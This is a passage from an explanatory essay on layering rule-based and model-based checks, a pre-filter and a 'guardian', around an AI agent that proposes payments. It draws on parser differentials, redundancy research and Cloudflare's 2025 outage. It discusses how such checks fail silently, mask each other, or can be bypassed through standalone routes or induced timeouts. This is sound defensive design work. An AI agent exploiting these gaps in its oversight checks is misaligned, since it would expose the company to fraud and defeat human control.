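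| Release | Send new patterns to small groups of computers first, and give customers more control over timing | In place by 6 August |

The build check and the interpreter's check both concern the number of inputs. The build check finds a mismatch before customers receive the software, while the interpreter's check protects a computer if a mismatch gets through anyway. The payments company could similarly refuse to release a guardian whose limit differs from the pre-filter's, and still have the payment code check the amount it is about to send.

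### One invoice, two amounts

Identical rules can give different verdicts if the stages read the same text differently. Suppose a German supplier sends an invoice in dollars for "48.000", which in Germany means forty-eight thousand. The pre-filter's parser, the code that turns text into values, reads the amount as $48, so the payment falls under the limit. The payment code uses a parser with European settings and sends $48,000. A repeated check in the guardian would catch this only if the guardian read the number as the payment code does.

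Momot and colleagues call such a disagreement a parser differential. They work in language-theoretic security, which treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language. One of their examples is Master Key, a group of Android flaws. One component verified the signature on an app's package and another installed the app, but the two could read the same package differently. An attacker could therefore get Android to verify one set of contents and install another. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

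The payments company can do the same by parsing each invoice once into an amount in cents and a currency, and having every later stage use those values instead of the original text. If the parser can't resolve an ambiguous amount such as "48.000", it should reject the invoice and request a clearer one. Momot and colleagues recommend rejecting invalid input before any processing, and they estimate that avoiding similar design flaws would have prevented 35 of 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

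Signing a message doesn't remove the problem. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* (2025) describes a flaw in ruby-saml, a library that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. The other service signs a message identifying the user, and ruby-saml used two parsers to verify it. An attacker could construct a message in which the parsers found different signatures. Each check passed, but the checks covered different parts of the message, so an attacker with one valid signature could log in as anyone. According to GitHub, a program should use only the exact part of a message that it has verified. At the payments company, the fingerprint in a signed pass should therefore cover the parsed amount and payee, and the payment code should send those same values to the bank.

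### Payments that change after the check

A check's result can also be out of date by the time the money moves, for example if a clerk edits a payment in the retry queue. To prevent this, the system should lock each payment after the check and treat any correction as a new payment that goes back to the pre-filter, just as PROCTOR's revised patches return to its mechanical checks. If a corrected payment still carries the old pass, the fingerprint won't match and the guardian will refuse the payment.

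If the approved list changes instead, the fingerprint still matches, so the guardian needs the pass's expiry time and rule version to detect the problem. A pass issued at 5 p.m. that lasts 60 seconds has expired by the time the retry job runs at 2 a.m., so the job has to send the payment through the pre-filter again. Even an unexpired pass could be a few seconds out of date, so it can't enforce a supplier's daily total.

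Websites can rely on an outdated check in a similar way. In Next.js, a layout is the part of the screen that several pages share, and it stays in place when a visitor moves between them. The authentication guide warns that a login check in a layout therefore doesn't run again for every page.

### Testing that the copies agree

An agreement test gives both copies the same inputs and reports any difference. It should compare the copies rule by rule:

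```
for each payment in test_payments:
    for each rule in [account, payee, limit]:
        a = prefilter_result(rule, payment, same_list)
        b = guardian_result(rule, payment, same_list)
        if a != b: report(rule, payment, a, b)
```

Comparing only the final verdicts can hide drift between the copies. If one copy has a $2,000 limit and the other a $5,000 limit, both still refuse a $3,200 payment to an unapproved supplier. The test passes because the payee rule is enough to refuse the payment in both copies, much as the wildcard made the 21st field irrelevant in CrowdStrike's tests.

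The company can start with the previous day's 10,000 payments, including the 2,000 that the pre-filter rejected. Running three rules in both copies takes about three seconds, and any payment between $2,000 and $5,000 will reveal the outdated limit. Smaller differences need deliberately chosen test cases. Suppose one copy accepts exactly $2,000 and the other refuses it. Amounts up to $100,000 have ten million possible values in cents, so a million random amounts have only about a one in ten chance of including $2,000. An engineer who adds $1,999.99, $2,000 and $2,000.01 to the test will find the difference.

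To catch differences in parsing, the test must start from the original text and include awkward cases such as "48.000", a missing currency or two amounts in one message. A fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of unusual inputs, can generate many more. One of the researchers who broke ruby-saml used a fuzzer to find an input that its parsers handled differently.

Passing an agreement test doesn't prove that two parsers always agree. Momot and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide whether two grammars are equivalent for every pair of context-free grammars, a common way to describe formats with nested parts. They recommend simpler formats, for which an algorithm can decide this. JSON, a common format for data sent between programs, can qualify if designers avoid complicated dependencies between fields.

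Two copies can also agree and both be wrong, as they would about the London office's invoices in pounds. So for at least some test cases, somebody should work out the correct answer from the written policy. When the copies disagree, the engineer should also consult the policy, because changing the newer copy to match the older one may spread the older one's mistake.

The test should run before every release of either stage and whenever somebody changes the limit, since that change may only involve editing a settings file, without a release. The test gives both copies the same approved list, so the team should separately compare the lists that the live stages use.

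### Reusing a verdict within one request

If several functions inside the guardian need to know whether a payment passes the hard rules, the guardian can run the rules once and keep the verdict until it has finished with that payment. Next.js's guide does this with its session check. Several parts of a page may call the check, but the server caches the result while it builds that page, so it doesn't repeat the database lookup.

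The cache has no effect in the functions that Next.js provides for changing data or answering direct requests. Every call there runs the check again, even if the same visitor passed it a moment earlier while loading a page.

The guardian can likewise reuse a verdict while it handles one request, provided that the payment can't change and every function uses the same rules and approved list. It should store the verdict under the payment's fingerprint, so that it can't apply the verdict to another payment in the same batch, and delete it when the request ends. The retry job shouldn't save the verdict with the payment, because each retry is a new request.

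## Watching for the harm that redundancy can do

Two copies of a rule can leave the company worse off than one would, even if they agree on every payment. The best-known argument of this kind is in Sagan (2004), *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more armed guards around American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, because extra components can introduce faults that disable the whole system, people relax when somebody else is also checking, and managers take more risks when a system seems safer.

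### Faults that come with the extra part

In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The other two engines gave enough thrust to fly, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems and left the crew with almost no control. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, uses an imaginary aircraft to show that adding engines can make such accidents more likely. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With n engines, the chance of a safe flight is

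0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ,

where the first term is the chance that no engine explodes and the second is the chance that every engine fails without exploding. The risk of disaster is 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two and 3.9% with four.

When either stage can veto a payment, a copied spending limit can't release one that the pre-filter has refused, but it can stop good payments. Suppose each stage keeps its own approved list and blocks all payments when that list is unavailable. If each list is down for 0.1% of the day, at different times, the company can't pay anyone for 2.9 minutes a day instead of 1.4. Sharing one list brings the figure back to 1.4 minutes, but if that list is corrupted, both stages check payments against the same bad data.

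At a nuclear site, the fault might be a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and every new recruit adds to that risk. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor, for instance by requiring two people for critical tasks. With code, the comparable risk is that somebody bribes an engineer who can edit it. An engineer who weakens only the guardian's copy of the check gains nothing on the normal route, because the pre-filter still refuses the payment. However, the guardian should have read-only access to the approved list, because write access would give a fraudster another way to add a name.

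### People who rely on the other check

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, since each could assume that the others would be thorough. This is plausible, but one crash can't show that a smaller group would have found the mistake.

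The size of the effect matters a great deal. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the force does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. Bunn multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 0.15. With that change, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was right.

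Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Only infiltration by insiders reduced security on its own. Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, while overconfidence led managers to open more risky sites until even a weak enemy became dangerous. Adding guards no longer backfired when managers also increased their capacity to supervise. The simulation uses assumed numbers, so it shows how the mechanisms could interact but not how strong they are.

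People may maintain a rule less carefully when they know another copy exists, even though the code itself runs the same way. The pre-filter's team may postpone fixing a broken test because "the guardian checks it anyway", while the guardian's team assumes that the pre-filter catches nearly everything. Naming one owner for each rule, including its copies, makes this less likely.

Overconfidence can also lead people to accept a known fault. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA knew the space shuttle's O-rings, which sealed joints in its booster rockets, were unreliable. Each ring had a backup, and no failure had breached both. Downer suggests this backup contributed to the decision to launch. At the payments company, a manager might propose clearing more actions without a guardian call because the guardian has its own copy of the hard rules. But if the cleared share rose from 90% to 95%, another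 5,000 actions a day would not be checked against that copy.

Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safety measures that stop them from doing their jobs, a problem Sagan does not list. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. Whoever wrote the month-end script did much the same by calling the guardian directly to save a step. If a second check causes many needless refusals, more people may look for a way around both checks.

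### More code and more ways to fail

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex, which can create new kinds of accident. For example, engineers had put a piece of zirconium inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow's criticism of redundancy compelling but reject the conclusion that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety. Engineers can often remove a hazard or make a mistake harder, for instance by using plugs that fit only the right sockets. The payments company could give its agent a tool that accepts a supplier number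 instead of a bank account, and have the payment code look up the account. The agent then could not propose paying a stranger's account, and neither stage would need to test whether the account number was well formed.

A related principle in computer security, economy of mechanism, is to keep protection as small and simple as possible. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained why in 1975, in a passage reproduced in Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017). A flaw that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, because ordinary users don't try forbidden paths. Finding it requires inspecting the software line by line, which works only if the design is small.

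A shared function with three simple rules is easy to inspect. Using signed passes to prove that the function has already run adds keys, expiry times and version numbers, each of which can go wrong. The complexity argument is therefore weak against the shared function but stronger against the signed passes.

| Mechanism | Where it arises | What an operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault | Code and the data it reads | Both stages stop, or start refusing the same good payments, at the same time |
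| Relaxing | Teams that maintain the rules | Failed tests and alarms stay open for days |
| Taking more risk | Managers and designers | Someone justifies a higher limit or a wider clearing rule by citing the other check |
| Working around checks | Teams with deadlines | New standalone callers and shared passwords appear |
| Complexity | Code that supports the copy | Engineers can't explain a refusal, or the checking code itself causes incidents |

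### A pre-filter that has quietly stopped

Suppose a new release of the pre-filter reads the wrong settings file, finds no spending limit and accepts every amount. The agent proposes a payment of $7,500. The pre-filter passes it, but the guardian refuses it using its own copy of the limit. The agent gets a refusal just as before, no money moves and nobody complains. Six months later, an engineer deletes the guardian's copy because it duplicates the pre-filter's. Unless the payment code enforces the limit, only the model can now stop a large payment.

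This is masking, in which one working check hides the failure of another. It can happen in the other direction too. While the pre-filter works, the guardian's copy has almost nothing to refuse, so a fault in it may stay hidden for years. Downer describes the same problem in the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had one part that did most of the work and a second in reserve. In 1995, the US aviation regulator warned that the reserve part could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster. The direct-call test reveals a dead copy in the guardian. To detect a dead pre-filter, the guardian can count the refusals that the pre-filter should have made:

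```
when a hard rule in the guardian refuses a payment:
    if the call came through the pre-filter:
        count(prefilter_miss, rule, payment, rule and list versions)
        alert the pre-filter's owner
    else:
        count(standalone_refusal, rule, caller)
```

The guardian's repeated checks normally refuse no payments that came through the pre-filter, because each payment has just passed an identical test. Even one refusal is therefore worth investigating. But the guardian's model might refuse 80 payments on an ordinary day, so a count of 90 could easily be chance.

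An event can occur while the pre-filter is still running. The copies may no longer match, somebody may have changed the payment after the first check, or the retry job may still be using the pre-filter's password. The company might also have removed a supplier from the list in the second or so between the two checks, which is harmless. If each stage records the rule and list versions it used, the owner can tell these causes apart.

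The alarm comes sooner for rules that the agent breaks often. The pre-filter rejects 2,000 payments a day, or one every 43 seconds on average, so a complete failure of its hard rules would usually trigger an alarm within a minute or two. But if malformed account numbers turn up only once a month, the count could stay at zero for weeks after the format test breaks. The company can cover rare cases without a repeated check. Every hour, it can send one forbidden test payment per rule through the normal route, addressed to an account it owns, and check that the pre-filter itself refuses it. It should also watch the pre-filter's total refusals and investigate if they fall from 2,000 a day to zero, which it can detect without a repeated check too.

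When the alarm sounds, the owner should also check the pre-filter's clearing rule, because a bad release may have broken that too and the owner can't tell from the guardian's count. Until somebody finds the cause, the company could switch off clearing and send every action to the guardian. That would cost up to $400 a day in model calls instead of $32, and would slow down 90,000 lookups.

### A limit check that took down websites

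A check can also cause an outage by handling a correct result badly. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the features it considers, and the network receives a new version of that file every few minutes.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a query to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The duplicates pushed a file listing a model's features past the software's limit of 200, although the model normally used about 60. The limit was sensible because the software reserved memory for the features in advance. The check correctly detected that the file was too large, but nobody had written code to handle that error, so the program stopped. Visitors to many websites saw error pages from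 about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and Cloudflare had restored everything by 17:06.

The fault was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare had updated only part of the database, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They eventually stopped distributing new files and restored an earlier one.

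Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who blocked bots then turned away many real visitors. The older software had replaced a missing answer with what looked like a real score. A guardian could make the same mistake if its code recorded a time-out as a risk score of zero and the next program treated zero as "safe". "No verdict" should be a separate result that every caller has to handle.

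The outage isn't evidence against repeating rules in particular, because the limit in this case was not a repeated check. It does show that even a simple check on internal data needs a plan for when it fails. One of Cloudflare's remedies was to treat configuration files it generates itself as cautiously as input from users. The payments company should do the same with its approved list. If a new list is empty, contains duplicates or has doubled in length, the guardian should reject it, keep the previous list and alert somebody.

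### When there is no verdict

In its later work on resilience, Cloudflare added an alternative to failing open or closed, which it calls "fail stale". Where possible, its software now uses the last configuration known to work. Otherwise, its teams have chosen case by case whether the software fails open or closed.

An old list of approved suppliers is useful for a short time, but it may still include one the company has just removed for fraud, so the guardian should stop using it after a fixed period. The table gives one possible policy for a payment and for a balance lookup that the pre-filter has referred to the guardian, perhaps because the agent asked for it at an unusual hour.

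| Problem | Payment | Balance lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list is missing | Use the last good list for up to 15 minutes, then hold payments | Continue, because a lookup doesn't need the list |
| Guardian's model times out | Try once more, then send the payment to a clerk | Run the lookup and record it |
| Pre-filter accepts but guardian's hard rule refuses | Refuse and raise the alarm | Doesn't arise, because the hard rules cover only payments |

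A rough calculation explains the difference. Let p be the share of affected actions that are forbidden, L the loss if a forbidden action runs and D the cost of delaying a legitimate one. Failing closed is cheaper if

pL > (1 − p)D.

Suppose a forbidden payment loses $5,000 and a delay costs $2 of a clerk's time. Failing closed is cheaper if more than about one payment in 2,500 is forbidden. For a lookup that would cause $1 of harm if forbidden and costs $0.05 to delay, the threshold is about one in 21. But a forbidden lookup of staff salaries might cause $1,000 of harm, which lowers the threshold to about one in 20,000, so the fact that a lookup is read-only is not enough reason to fail open.

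p may be much higher during a failure than on a normal day, because an attacker can cause failures deliberately. If payments go through whenever the model times out, a fraudster only has to attach an invoice long enough to cause a timeout.

Cloudflare's outage produced both kinds of failure. Its login service, Access, showed an error page to people who couldn't authenticate, so none of them reached the application behind it. People who had already logged in could continue. Its email security service lost one source of information about senders but kept processing messages. It detected spam less accurately, with no critical effect on customers.

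The form of a rule affects what happens when its data is incomplete. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. If a supplier is missing from an approved list by mistake, the rule refuses the payment and the supplier complains. If a fraudster is missing from a list of blocked payees, the payment goes out and perhaps nobody notices.

Failing closed also delays work until the system recovers. When Cloudflare restored its file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its customer dashboard. A four-hour guardian outage would leave about 1,300 payments waiting, and the guardian would need 33 minutes to judge them one at a time, in addition to handling normal traffic. The company should release them gradually and send each one through the pre-filter again.

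### Removing a repeated check

If no standalone caller can exist, the guardian's copy of the check is useful mainly for revealing a broken pre-filter, and the hourly test payments can do that with less code to maintain. The company can also remove the copy if the payment code enforces the rule on every payment, because removing it would not let any forbidden payment through.

Copies that the company can't keep in agreement are a harder case. Suppose a vendor runs the guardian and updates the guardian's approved list once a week. The guardian refuses every new supplier for several days and the alarm goes off each morning, so staff learn to ignore it. They will probably ignore it when the pre-filter stops, too. The company should remove the copy, but it should first close the standalone routes or put the rule in the payment code, because otherwise those routes would have no payee rule.

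A long record without refusals is a poor reason to remove the guardian's copy of a check, because even a useful copy would refuse nothing on the normal route, where the pre-filter has already applied the same check.

The company can test the effect of removing each stage by switching off one at a time in a copy of the system that isn't connected to the bank. Running this test in production could cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. For the test, the company should replace the guardian's model with a few lines of code that approve everything, so that the model's own rejections don't conceal a missing rule.

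Suppose the payment code already enforces all three hard rules. The builder sends 2,000 forbidden payments through the pre-filter, 200 straight to the guardian and 50 straight to the payment code, then counts how many reach a simulated bank.

| Hard rules switched off in | Sent through pre-filter | Sent to guardian | Sent to payment code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
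| Guardian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment code | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Switching off the guardian's rules lets nothing through, so the company can remove them without losing protection on these routes. If the payment code had no hard rules, the guardian's row would be 0, 200 and 50, and removing the guardian's rules would expose the company to every standalone call.

If a rule has three copies, switching off one leaves two that can still mask each other's faults. The builder should therefore also run the test with the rules active in only one stage at a time. If the payment code alone lets 30 of the 2,000 payments through, it has a fault that the earlier stages were hiding, and the company should fix it before removing any copy.

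Bunn recommends a similar approach for nuclear sites, where mock attackers with harmless weapons test the guards. Because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk, Bunn wants independent teams to design the exercises. At the payments company, someone outside both teams should choose the test payments.

Even a good test covers only the routes somebody thought of. Before deleting the copy, the company can leave it running in production for a month, including the month-end batch, and have it record the payments it would have refused instead of stopping them. The builder should confirm that the payment code refused every payment the copy recorded.
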